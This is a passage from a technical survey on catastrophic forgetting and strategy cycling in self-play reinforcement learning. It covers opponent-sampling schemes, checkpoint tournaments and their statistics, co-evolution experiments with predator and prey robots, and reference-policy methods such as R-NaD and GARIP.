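| Rule | Expected draws of checkpoint 1 in 1,000 rounds | Expected draws of checkpoint 500 | Oldest half's share of games in round 1,000 |
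|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.5 | 0.7 | 50% |
| Proportional to number | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Inverse square | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.06% |

The last column matters most for forgetting. The gradient depends on the learner's current opponents, so a skill can fade even if the learner practised it often long ago. The inverse-square rule gives the older half of the pool almost no weight in the objective, so it behaves much like naive self-play. The paper that proposed the rule reports cycling in a repeated form of rock-paper-scissors and suggests that the rule may over-correct. The uniform rule never drops an opponent, though it wastes many games on beginners.

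However, uniform sampling gives the learner less practice against each opponent as the pool grows. In a pool of 1,000, the learner meets each opponent on average once every thousand games. If only one checkpoint plays some odd strategy, that may be too few games for the learner to remember how to counter it.

*ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulator, changed how it chose opponents partway through training. For the first 3 million time steps, it drew them mostly from recent checkpoints, until progress levelled off. It then drew most of them from the whole history with linearly increasing weights, and kept a small share of hand-written opponents. The paper attributes the plateau to too much emphasis on the newest opponents. That is plausible, but a learner can also stop improving because its network or its updates are too small.

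### Averaging the policies themselves

Fictitious play, the older method behind fictitious self-play, maintains an average of past policies and trains each new policy against that average. Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, give the update as

new average = k/(k+1) × old average + 1/(k+1) × best response,

with k counting up from 0. The random starting policy gets weight 0 in the first update, and after 100 updates each best response makes up exactly 1% of the average. Nothing drops out, but the average becomes sluggish, as a brilliant new policy found at the hundredth update changes it by only 1%.

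Training a second network to imitate the average of the past policies means the developer doesn't have to keep them all. The imitator can forget too, though, unless its examples come evenly from all of those policies. It may also be unable to represent the average. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network that can only output one preferred angle plus some noise will steer toward the obstacle. Karthikeyan and Pant attribute overfitting to recent opponents and neglect of older ones to this limitation. They use a diffusion model instead, which builds each action by removing noise in steps and can represent both turns. In racing and other simulated games, they report success rates on average 30 times as high as those of standard reinforcement learning methods. They compared whole methods, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from remembering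 old opponents.

### Staying close to an earlier policy

A trainer without a pool can penalise the learner for moving away from an earlier version of itself:

J_t(θ) − β × D(earlier policy, current policy)

Here D measures how much the two policies differ in their choice of actions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Distillation uses the same kind of measure to train one network to copy another's choices. Some versions of PPO include such a penalty, but they compare the learner with the policy just before the latest update, so the penalty doesn't limit how far the learner can drift over thousands of updates.

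Kaplanis and colleagues extended the idea to longer timescales. Their agent is a chain of eight networks, and only the first one plays. Each network copies its neighbours and resists changes to its own policy. This resistance is four times stronger in each successive network, so it is about 16,000 times stronger in the last than in the first. The slower networks keep the playing network close to its past policies, and the method works without marked task boundaries.

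The experiment used four-legged robots that wrestle in a simulated ring, with each agent trained only against its latest version. At the end of training, the agents with the chain beat almost all of their past selves and lost narrowly to a few very late ones. Ordinary PPO agents with weak penalties lost to many of their past selves. Those with strong penalties barely forgot, but were worse than the chained agents at every stage of training. A single penalty strength therefore meant a tradeoff between keeping old skills and learning new ones, which the chain reduced. The evidence is thin because the new method was run only three times, in one game.

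The drawbacks include seven extra networks and a slow start, which Kaplanis and colleagues attribute to the chain preserving its useless initial policy. The slow networks also can't serve as backups. In a separate test with walking robots that alternated between two bodies, even the slowest network did badly on the old body soon after a switch.

A subtler limit is that the method applies the penalty only in states that the playing network visits. In the card game, once every card is blue, the penalty compares only the replies to blue. It slows the change in b + u, and protects the reply to red only to the extent that it stops the network from learning the reply to blue. The wrestlers probably did better because matches against old and new opponents take place in the same ring and involve similar positions.

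Other methods penalise changes to the weights instead of changes in behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change. Tomilin and colleagues measured its effects in their easiest kitchens, where a score of 1 means delivering soup as fast as one perfect cook could. Agents trained on the tasks in sequence without EWC ended with an average score of 0.05 over all tasks and a forgetting score of 0.70. The forgetting score is a time-weighted average of how much of each task's original score was lost. With EWC, the average score rose to 1.00 and forgetting fell to 0.02, but the agents learned new kitchens more slowly. These are cooperative tasks with clear boundaries, so the results are a weak guide to how well weight penalties would work against opponents that never stop changing.

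In *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games*, Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020) instead penalise complex policies. They reason that simpler policies should cope better when other agents change, and they found the approach promising in both cooperative and competitive games.

### One network per strategy

The surest way to keep a policy is to freeze it and train a new network for the next one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a family of methods, do this by training each new network against a mixture of all the frozen ones. A new network may still lack skills that the frozen ones have. This approach also takes a lot of training, because every new network has to learn how to move and how the game works before it can learn any strategy, all against opponents that are already good. The trainer must also decide when to stop training each network,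 which is difficult because one that has temporarily stalled looks the same as one that has found its best response.

Neural population learning (NeuPL), from Liu and colleagues, puts all the strategies into one network. An extra input specifies the mixture of opponents to respond to, so changing that input changes the strategy. Sharing weights reintroduces interference between strategies, but every strategy stays in training, so the gradient always includes a term for each.

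Liu and colleagues tested the method on running-with-scissors, a game in which players collect rocks, papers and scissors on a grid and can guess an opponent's choice from which items are missing. They trained new agents against fixed mixtures of strategies from one NeuPL run. Agents that started with random weights could beat a mixture of two simple strategies, but failed against mixtures of four or seven despite prolonged training. Agents that started with the trained NeuPL network's perception and memory components succeeded. A NeuPL population of eight strategies also beat PSRO populations of the same size, even when PSRO had twice as many training updates.

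The training budget has to cover every strategy, so with eight strategies each gets an eighth of the games. The developer still has to choose which strategy to play. Against an unknown opponent, the developer usually draws one at random from an equilibrium mixture, as with a pool of checkpoints.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network may also stop improving because it has become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) separates this from forgetting and lists common warning signs, such as growing average weights and units that have stopped responding to any input. Replaying old games protects against forgetting, but the usual treatment for lost plasticity is to reset some of the network's units to new random values, which could erase old skills.

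A changing task can cause either forgetting or plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, finds overwhelming evidence that this change contributes to plasticity loss, but no agreed mechanism. It reports an argument by Elsayed and Mahmood that changes in the correct answer have more to do with forgetting, because in theory a network can adapt to them by adjusting only its last layer. In self-play, an opponent that requires a new reply in a familiar position would then mainly cause forgetting, while one that creates unfamiliar positions would be more likely to cause plasticity loss.

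Most plasticity experiments switch tasks abruptly, which may exaggerate the risk of plasticity loss in self-play, where the learner's latest version changes gradually. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks can keep their plasticity when the task changes gradually, and that mixing samples from old and new tasks reduces the loss after an abrupt change. An opponent pool mixes tasks in much the same way, so it may help with both forgetting and plasticity loss.

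Forgetting and loss of plasticity need separate measurements. To measure forgetting, the experimenter freezes the learner and has it play its old opponents. To measure plasticity, the experimenter lets it train and records how quickly it learns. Tomilin and colleagues study plasticity by repeating the same sequence of kitchens several times. Lower scores on a kitchen between visits show forgetting, while slower progress during later visits points to lost plasticity. The same design would work in self-play. The experimenter would train the current checkpoint against an opponent it used to beat, and train a fresh network against that opponent for comparison. If the checkpoint recovers in far fewer games than the fresh network needs, it forgot the reply but can still learn. If it takes longer than the fresh network, replaying old opponents is unlikely to be enough.

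## Measuring forgetting with tournaments against past versions

A developer who saved checkpoints during training can look for forgetting by having them play one another:

1. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals during training.
2. Have every pair play a fixed number of games.
3. Enter the results in a win-rate matrix with the checkpoints in order of age.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. A hundred checkpoints make 4,950 pairs, so at 30 games per pair, the number used in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, the tournament takes 148,500 games. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon cut the number of matches by a factor of 100 by entering only every tenth version from a run of 500. Long-term trends are still visible with this smaller sample, but it can miss a failure that lasts for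 only a few versions.

### Reading the matrix

Here are three invented training runs with six checkpoints each. Each number is the percentage of games the checkpoint in the row wins against the older one in the column. The missing half of each table would repeat the same results from the older checkpoint's side.

| Steady progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 60 | | | | |
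| Checkpoint 3 | 69 | 60 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 77 | 69 | 60 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 84 | 77 | 69 | 60 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 88 | 84 | 77 | 69 | 60 |

| Cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 80 | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 20 | 80 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 50 | 20 | 80 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 20 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |

| Loss to one old version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
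|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 2 | 60 | | | | |
| Checkpoint 3 | 69 | 60 | | | |
| Checkpoint 4 | 77 | 69 | 60 | | |
| Checkpoint 5 | 84 | 35 | 69 | 60 | |
| Checkpoint 6 | 88 | **20** | 77 | 69 | 60 |

With steady progress, every number is above 50, and the numbers rise towards the left because older opponents are easier to beat. In the cycle, the same number repeats along each diagonal. Every checkpoint beats the one before it, loses to the one two steps back, and ties with the one three steps back.

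In the last table, the column for checkpoint 2 shows forgetting. Checkpoints 3 and 4 beat checkpoint 2, but the agent lost that ability between checkpoints 4 and 5. If every later version had lost to checkpoint 2, the whole column would be low, and the agent would never have learned to beat it.

The bottom row alone shows which old versions beat the final agent. With 100 checkpoints, filling in that row takes 99 pairings, compared with 4,950 for the full matrix. The rest of the matrix helps identify when the agent lost a skill and which checkpoints still have it.

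### Three summary numbers

Large matrices are hard to compare by eye, so researchers reduce them to a few numbers. The average win rate against the past is the mean of the bottom row, and the minimum win rate is its lowest entry. The Nash weight is the total probability given to old versions in an equilibrium of the game where each player picks a checkpoint and the matrix sets the payoffs.

| Invented run | Average win rate | Minimum win rate | Nash weight on old versions |
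|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 76% | 60% | 0% |
| Cycle | 50% | 20% | 83% |
| Loss to one old version | 63% | 20% | 72% |

The average win rate is a poor way to detect isolated failures. If the final agent has 100 old opponents and its win rate against one of them falls from 85% to 20%, the average drops by only 0.65 percentage points. The average also depends on when the developer saved checkpoints, since a pool full of weak early checkpoints raises any agent's average.

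The minimum win rate, which DeepMind also reported for AlphaStar, reveals a bad loss to a single old version however large the pool is. But it is the same for the cycle and the isolated loss, even though the final agent loses to two old versions in the cycle and only one in the isolated case.

The Nash weights show more about how the checkpoints relate to one another. In the run with the isolated loss, the equilibrium assigns a probability of 28% to checkpoint 2, 44% to checkpoint 4 and 28% to checkpoint 6. Checkpoint 4 gets the most weight, even though checkpoint 6 beats it in 69% of games, because it is the best remaining counter to checkpoint 2. A developer who wanted to recover the lost skill would start with checkpoint 4.

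However, the Nash weight doesn't measure how badly the new agent loses. If there are only two checkpoints and the older one wins 51% of games, the equilibrium gives it all the weight. The weights can also change a lot when new checkpoints join. In one run in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, the 92nd checkpoint had the largest weight of the first 92, around 3%. After eight more joined, its weight fell to around 1% and the 34th had the largest. As the paper points out, this doesn't mean that all 66 checkpoints after the 34th were weaker.

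Stanley and Miikkulainen proposed the dominance tournament, a summary that takes less computation. A new version counts as progress only if it beats every earlier version that counted as progress. By this rule, the run with the isolated loss made no progress after checkpoint 4. Miconi and Channon object that such a short list of versions discards a lot of information about the run.

### Losses that are only chance

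The minimum is also very sensitive to noise. Suppose the final agent truly has a 50% chance of winning against each of 100 old versions, and plays 50 games against each. The standard deviation of one result is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 7.1 percentage points.

The lowest of 100 such results is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, which is 50 − 2.5 × 7.1 ≈ 32%. The exact binomial probability that at least one of the 100 results is 32% or lower is 54%, so an agent with no weakness against any particular version would probably appear to have one. To be reasonably sure that the lowest result isn't due to chance, the developer would need to see a minimum of 26% or lower, which happens by chance in about 5% of such tournaments.

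Playing more games against every opponent helps, but slowly. The typical minimum is 41% with 200 games per opponent and 46% with 1,000. Replaying only the opponents with the worst results takes fewer games. After the 5,000 games of the original tournament, another 5,000 would give the ten worst opponents 500 new games each, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If the true win rate against an opponent is 32%, the new estimate should stay near 32%, but if it is 50% and the first result was bad luck, the new estimate should be close to 50%. The developer should leave the original games out of the new estimate, because the opponents were chosen for the low win rates in those games.

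The average pools all 5,000 games, so its standard deviation is only 0.7 points. Single cells of a full matrix are much noisier. At 30 games per pair, about one in ten evenly matched pairs will score 20 to 10 or more lopsidedly by chance. A band or a whole column of losses is therefore much better evidence than one dark cell.

### What robot predators and prey showed

These tournaments come from research on competitive co-evolution, in which two populations of programs, such as predators and prey, evolve against each other. In each generation, the programs that score best survive and produce randomly altered copies. Scores against current opponents are a poor measure of progress, because if both populations improve at the same pace, neither side's scores change. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in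 the same place. For the same reason, a self-play agent's win rate against its latest copy is a poor measure of its progress.

Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the Red Queen*, had the best individual of each generation play the best opponent of every earlier generation. They plotted the results as a triangle of shaded cells, which they called a "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot. They expected continual progress to appear as a smooth change of shade and cycling as diagonal bands.

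Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, added opponents from later generations, which turns the triangle into a square, and called this a master tournament. Their predator was a simulated wheeled robot with a camera, and their prey was twice as fast but could sense only objects within a few centimetres. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, and they tested every robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. They repeated the experiment ten times.

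Averaged over the ten runs, performance in the master tournament did not improve. In single runs, periods of improvement sometimes ended in a sudden drop, and late robots did not reliably beat much earlier opponents. Watching the robots, Nolfi and Floreano found two broad strategies on each side:

- Predators that chased could catch prey that sat still by a wall.
- Prey that kept moving fast could outrun those chasers.
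- Predators that stayed put and waited could catch fast-moving prey when it came close.
- Prey that sat still was safe from a predator that only waited.

In the best run, the prey started moving fast at generation 21, abandoned this strategy after 15 generations, and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. At each switch the robots improved against their current opponents, but these improvements didn't accumulate.

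Without these observations of behaviour, the matrix would have been weaker evidence of a cycle. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) examined 22 published plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had the regular bands that Cliff and Miller expected. Cartlidge and Bullock showed that a tartan pattern can come from either random drift or irregular cycling, in which strategies return at uneven intervals. They recommend additional checks that depend on the game, such as marking every generation in which the best player mostly throws rock.

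Miconi and Channon used the matrix to find moments when a population lost a skill. They evolved jointed block creatures that competed for control of a cube. One population produced a champion that could beat every sampled opponent the other population would ever produce, but its next sampled champion was worse in the long run. A more specialised creature had displaced the better strategy by scoring higher against the current opponent, and the other population soon found a counter to the specialist.

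### When a better matrix doesn't mean a better agent

Nolfi and Floreano also tried a "Hall of Fame", which saves the best robot of every generation and draws opponents at random from the whole history. This is close to fictitious self-play. The robots' performance now rose steadily in the master tournament, and they beat most of their past opponents. In matches against robots from the ordinary runs, the Hall of Fame robots tended to do better, though by less than the difference between the matrices suggested.

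They then gave the prey a camera. Both populations now improved over the generations, even with ordinary training. The Hall of Fame again produced better master tournament results, but three of the four head-to-head comparisons favoured the robots trained without it. Results varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence that the Hall of Fame made the robots worse, but better evidence that the master tournament exaggerated the Hall of Fame's benefit. Robots trained with the Hall of Fame have already practised against opponents from the whole history, which is what the master tournament tests, while ordinary training spends more of its games on strong recent opponents.

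To check for this problem, Miconi and Channon also had each creature play opponents from other runs. Some champions that had beaten every opponent from their own run did much worse against outsiders than other champions with the same perfect record. One population with no perfect records did better against outsiders than a population with several. Miconi and Channon compare relying on a single run's matrix to confusing a training set with a test set.

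Researchers distinguish three kinds of progress: local (improvement against current opponents), historical (against past opponents) and global (against all possible opponents). A tournament between checkpoints measures the first two. It also gives weak evidence of global progress if later checkpoints do better than earlier ones against opponents from still later in training, which none of them has met. But those opponents come from the same run and may have trained against the checkpoints they are used to test.

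### A larger comparison

*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) followed simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, with five runs per method. The simplest method, Vanilla, showed neither historical nor global progress. Under two other methods, robots kept improving against the final generation's opponents until somewhere between generations 80,000 and 120,000.

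*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four methods designed to avoid cycling, with ten runs of 75 billion simulation steps for each method. The predators and prey were again wheeled, but now had recurrent neural networks that can remember earlier moments of a chase.

- **Archive** is the Hall of Fame method, with an archive that keeps growing.
- **Maxsolve\*** limits the archive to 25,000 robots and removes those that others outperform.
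- **Archive\*** has ten populations that contribute to one shared archive, so that the opponents are more varied.
- **Generalist** has no archive. It keeps 80 robots on each side, trains copies of ten of them against ten opponents for 20 generations, and then tests the copies against all 80 opponents. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on this wider test.

To measure historical progress, Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten equal phases and had the final robots play opponents from each phase. If a run had progressed steadily, older opponents would always be easier to beat. All four methods made progress overall, but older opponents were consistently easier only with Generalist. With Archive and Maxsolve\*, the pattern held only for the last four phases. With Archive\*, it held for the last three phases for predators and the last five for prey.

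They also took the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and had every predator play every prey. A predator's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the sooner it catches the prey. The prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive\* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
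| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the others on both sides, and Archive\* was significantly better than Archive. These results support testing changes against opponents outside the current training set, and suggest that a varied archive is better than one from a single long family line. All four methods had the same number of simulation steps, including the steps that Generalist spent on its wider tests, so extra computation doesn't explain the result. But the experiment covers only one game and has no equivalent of naive self-play for comparison.

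Scores varied widely around these averages depending on the opponent, with standard deviations of around 0.4 in every group. One Generalist predator was usually effective, but it spun harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. Even the two best Generalist predators scored below 0.5 against one of the 30 prey champions from the other methods.

### Strategies the run never visited

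A matrix of checkpoints can't reveal a weakness to a strategy that no checkpoint plays. Nolfi and Floreano tested for such weaknesses by freezing their best robots and evolving new opponents from scratch against each one. In three of their four set-ups, the new opponents soon beat the frozen robots. Those three included the set-up in which prey had cameras and the one with five different arenas, where at least some master tournaments had shown clear progress.

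The fourth set-up had 13 obstacles, and robots that could detect a lamp on their opponent. New prey could still learn to escape the best predators, but in eight runs out of ten, new predators caught the champion prey less than 15% of the time. Nolfi and Floreano explain that the first new predators almost never caught this prey, so evolution had almost no successes to build on. The champion predators from the original co-evolution did better, catching the prey at least 25% of the time in nine of the ten runs. Failing to find a counter-strategy is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

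### The retraining test

Even for strategies that the run did visit, the matrix can't separate forgetting from a forced trade-off between old and new opponents. Retraining the late agent on both can, if the developer adds some controls:

1. Choose several old checkpoints that the late agent loses to and several recent opponents that it beats. Set aside a few similar checkpoints from each period for the final test.
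2. Train one copy of the late agent against both groups, with half of its games against each.
3. Train a second copy against only the old group and a third against only the recent group, for the same number of games.
4. Freeze the copies and measure their win rates against both groups and the checkpoints set aside.

The results might look like this:

| Agent | Win rate against old group | Win rate against recent group |
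|---|---|---|
| Late agent before retraining | 20% | 65% |
| Copy trained on old group only | 85% | 40% |
| Copy trained on recent group only | 20% | 70% |
| Copy trained on both, after forgetting | 80% | 67% |
| Copy trained on both, with a trade-off | 50% | 50% |

Training one copy against the old group shows that the agent can still learn the missing reply, and training another against the recent group shows that more training alone doesn't bring it back. If the copy trained against both does well against both, the forgetting was avoidable. If it doesn't, the developer can repeat the test with a quarter or three quarters of the games against the old group. If every improvement against one group comes with more losses against the other, and a larger network trained from scratch has the same problem, a forced trade-off becomes the more likely explanation.

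The held-out checkpoints are meant to detect overfitting. Nolfi and Floreano's new opponents used simple, specialised strategies to beat individual champions, and a retrained agent could likewise learn a trick that works only against the frozen copies it trained against. A recovery that doesn't carry over to neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence that the agent has relearned the general skill.

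A trade-off may also come from the agent's sensors. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that some tasks may have no general strategy, so the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats the current opponent. Their prey without cameras found a strategy that combined sitting and fleeing. It circled slowly and sped away when it sensed a predator, which could in principle have worked against both kinds of predator. But it had no sensors facing diagonally backwards, so it often noticed the predator too late. Retraining that robot would probably have shown a trade-off, and a larger network would not have removed it, because the network would still have lacked the information those sensors would have provided.

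## Controlled experiments in small games

A checkpoint matrix can show that an agent cycled, but not whether a different choice of training opponents would have prevented it. Testing this requires training several agents that differ only in that choice, which is practical in small games because each training run takes little compute.

### Repeated rock-paper-scissors

*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* used a version of rock-paper-scissors with ten throws per game. Each player can see the last three pairs of throws, and the higher scorer wins, with ties broken at random. An opponent's next throw may depend on the previous ones, so the learner has patterns to discover. Every learner used PPO and trained for 12,800 games. The experimenters saved 100 checkpoints from each run and had every pair play 30 games.

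| Training opponents | Pattern among the checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Latest version only (naive self-play) | Beat their immediate predecessor, then alternated between losing and winning against older ones |
| Newer half of the history | Usually beat the newer half of their predecessors, but lost to those just outside it |
| Full history, sampled evenly | Beat most of their predecessors |
| PSRO, which uses an equilibrium mixture of frozen policies | Improved at first, but those after the 37th lost to numbers 20 to 26 |

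The newer-half run shows that training against a pool can fail to protect a learner against opponents just outside it. Checkpoint 60, for example, trained against roughly checkpoints 30 to 59, and checkpoints in its position tended to lose to opponents only slightly older than those in the pool. Earlier checkpoints had beaten these opponents while they were still in the pool, so the learner had lost an ability it once had. In the full-history run, one policy could beat most of a long line of predecessors, which suggests that the loss was avoidable in this game. That points to forgetting, although the two runs produced different predecessors.

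PSRO also keeps old policies, so its losses are more surprising. A policy joined the pool only after winning 72% of 50 games against the current mixture. Checkpoints 20 to 26 may never have passed that test, or the equilibrium may have given them too little weight in later training.

Each matrix comes from a single run. The paper describes these runs as representative of many others, so the broad patterns are probably reliable, but there is no reason to expect the trouble to start at the 37th checkpoint in another run.

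In the full-history run, whose matrix looks best, each checkpoint tended to lose to later ones. The safest policy in this game is to throw at random, and a learner that found it would break even against every checkpoint. The full-history agents must therefore still have been predictable, so their matrix does not show that they were hard to exploit.

Naive self-play looks much better in a second comparison in the same paper, which treats the 100 checkpoints from each run as a team and lets each team choose the best mixture of its checkpoints to play against the other. As training went on, the teams came out nearly even, and naive self-play did slightly better than full-history sampling and PSRO. According to the paper, naive self-play quickly cycles through policies that favour rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those three is close to an equilibrium, much like the pool in the disc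 game.

PSRO's results also depended heavily on the test for joining the pool. When a new policy had to win 60% of 30 games, the pool grew to 332 policies and the run took more than two days. When it had to win 85%, no new policy joined and the run ended after four minutes. The first policy in the pool plays almost at random, so nothing can reliably beat it. A learner with no advantage still passes the 60% test, which takes 18 wins, about 18% of the time, but it passes the 85% test, which takes 26, only about three times in 100,000. Many of the 332 policies may therefore have joined by luck.

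### Older opponents in wrestling and badminton

Rock-paper-scissors requires no physical skill, so it is a poor guide to games in which agents must first learn to move. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids and four-legged "ants" to compete in several games. In one game, two ants start face to face, and each tries to reach a goal behind the other. When each ant trained against the other's latest version, one became better early in training and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen older versions was more stable and produced more robust policies.

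The weaker ant loses nearly every game, so it gets little information about which changes would help. This failure differs from both cycling and forgetting, and it cannot occur when a single network plays both sides. Playing against an older version of its rival gives the weaker ant a chance to win.

Bansal and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing training opponents in sumo, where each wrestler tries to knock the other down or push it out of the ring. They sampled opponents from the full history of versions, the newest half, the newest fifth, or the latest version only. Agents that trained only against the latest version did worst.

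This benefit did not reappear in RoboSumo, a similar wrestling simulation. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) compared agents trained against the latest, the best, or a random past opponent. The latest-opponent agents finished within one percentage point of even against each of the other two groups, less than the reported uncertainty. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, the latest-opponent agents apparently beat the random-opponent agents by about 54 to 46. These matches were between final agents, so they might not reveal a weakness to an old checkpoint, but they show that sampling older opponents doesn't always produce a stronger player.

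The badminton experiment in *ShuttleArena* has a better design for isolating the effect of opponents. In each of five independent runs, training split into two branches at 3 million steps. One kept drawing mostly recent checkpoints, and the other switched to a broader mix of opponents:

- 70% came from the whole history, with newer checkpoints more likely.
- 20% came from the most recent part of training.
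- 10% were hand-written opponents.

The branch with recent opponents made little further progress, while the branch with a broader range of opponents kept improving until 5 or 6 million steps. Both branches started from the same network, so limited network size cannot explain why only one stalled. Individual runs varied, but the branches' average ratings clearly diverged.

The older checkpoints may not fully explain this result, because the share of hand-written opponents also doubled at the split, from 5% to 10%. The ratings also come from matches against checkpoints saved throughout training. As with the Hall of Fame robots, this favours the learner that practised against opponents from the whole history.

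Some of the measured progress also depended on the exact simulator. In the main run, the policy from 6 million steps won 86.5% of rallies against the one from 3 million. When the experimenters reduced air drag by 20% without retraining either policy, the later policy won only 54%, so much of its advantage was specific to how the shuttlecock flew in training.

### Strong against relatives, weaker against strangers

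*BRExIt* gives a clearer example of steady progress in Connect Four, where each of three successive checkpoints beat the earlier ones. The checkpoints came from a PPO agent that sampled opponents evenly from its full history, and each pair of checkpoints played 1,000 games. The paper chose Connect Four partly because skill differences decide most games.

The checkpoints ranked differently against an outside opponent. The experimenters measured how much search a simple program needed to beat each checkpoint 80% of the time. The program needed 95 simulated games per move against the earliest checkpoint and 79 against each of the other two, so the agent that lost to both of its successors was the hardest for this program to beat. The paper labelled the 200,000-game agent "strong" and the 600,000-game agent "weak".

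One explanation in the paper is that later checkpoints learned to exploit weaknesses of their predecessors that unrelated players don't have. Another is that the earliest agent's more random play upset the program's short-sighted plans. If the second is right, the early agent may understand Connect Four no better than the later ones, and it might lose its advantage against a deeper search. The result comes from one training run and one kind of outside opponent, but it shows that the ranking in a perfectly ordered matrix can reverse against a player from outside the run.

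Training against a larger set of opponents can improve results against ones not seen in training. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash one another. A language model writes and edits the programs, and the simulator scores them. Each round is a search for a new program that does well in a battle against all the previous winners at once.

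Programs from a single round had trained against only one opponent. Of 294 programs written by humans, 283 lost to or tied with at least one program from the round, but any one program from the round beat only about 28% of the 294, which is a clear example of overfitting to a training opponent.

With more rounds, the new programs did better against human-written programs not used in training. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour. This fits the idea that a growing set of opponents rewards general strategies, but later rounds can start their search from earlier winners, so some of the improvement may come from longer search. Kumar and colleagues keep every old winner in the battle partly to prevent cycling. Better results against human-written programs are evidence of wider competence, but don't by themselves show that cycling stopped.

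### Pulling the learner towards a moving reference

All of these experiments changed the opponents. Another approach leaves the opponents alone and pulls the learner towards a reference policy, much like the penalties for staying close to an earlier policy. Three versions differ in how the reference moves:

- A fixed reference never changes. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) uses one, such as a policy that chooses every action equally often.
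- A snapshot reference is a copy of the learner that the trainer replaces every K updates. R-NaD uses this method, and a version of it trained DeepNash to play the hidden-information board game Stratego.
- A running-average reference moves a little towards the learner at every update. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, proposes this version.

The disc game shows why such a pull can stop a cycle. With a step size of 0.1, each step of naive self-play multiplies the learner's distance from the centre by 1.005. Suppose the learner has circled long enough for its average position to be at the centre. If it also moves 2% of the way towards that average after each step, its distance is multiplied by a further 0.98, which makes the combined factor about 0.985. The learner therefore spirals inwards.

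At the centre, the learner's strategy matches its average, so the pull disappears. A fixed reference anywhere else would keep pulling the learner away from the equilibrium. MMD therefore has to weaken its pull during training to reach an exact equilibrium, while the other two methods don't.

Savcı tested the method in small games where exploitability could be calculated exactly. Across ten random seeds in games with ten choices per player, the final policies had a combined exploitability of 0.003 with default settings, compared with 0.09 for R-NaD and 2.5 for naive self-play. R-NaD matched the method after tuning. A strong pull can make the learner and its average converge to the same wrong policy. This began at a pull of 20% in games with six choices, but at only 2% in games with twelve.

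A reference can also be too old. Savcı tested this in the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A running average that moves 1% of the way to the learner at each update stays about 100 updates behind it. A snapshot replaced every 200 updates is also 100 behind on average, but almost 200 behind just before each replacement. Ten of the 40 runs with the snapshot ended in an easily exploited policy, while none of the 40 with the running average did. Replacing the snapshot every 100 updates removed these failures. Across all the settings Savcı tried, however, the failure rates of the running average and the snapshot were statistically indistinguishable, at 25% and 32%.

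### Was cycling the reason?

Savcı also trained agents in four board games, with eight seeds per method, then froze each agent and trained a new attacker against it. The table gives the attackers' average win rates, so lower numbers are better. The fictitious self-play agents trained against an average of their past policies and had no reference.

| Game | Running average | Snapshot | Fixed reference | Naive self-play | Fictitious self-play |
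|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 43% | 44% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Othello | 55% | 67% | 92% | 94% | 86% |
| Animal Shogi | 43% | 52% | 87% | 25% | 58% |
| Hex | 92% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The moving references helped a lot in Connect Four and Othello. In Hex, every agent was easy to beat, even after ten times as much training. In Animal Shogi, a relative of Japanese chess played on a 3×4 board, naive self-play was the hardest to exploit. Savcı explains this by arguing that a moving reference helps only where naive self-play cycles, and that naive self-play doesn't cycle in Animal Shogi.

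Attackers' win rates against the naive agent fell during training, from 52% after 250 updates to 35% after 500 and 28% after 1,000. The naive agent also beat the running-average agent 59% to 40% and the snapshot agent 67% to 32%. These results show that naive self-play made progress in this game, but they don't rule out cycling, since a learner can improve overall while returning to earlier styles of play.

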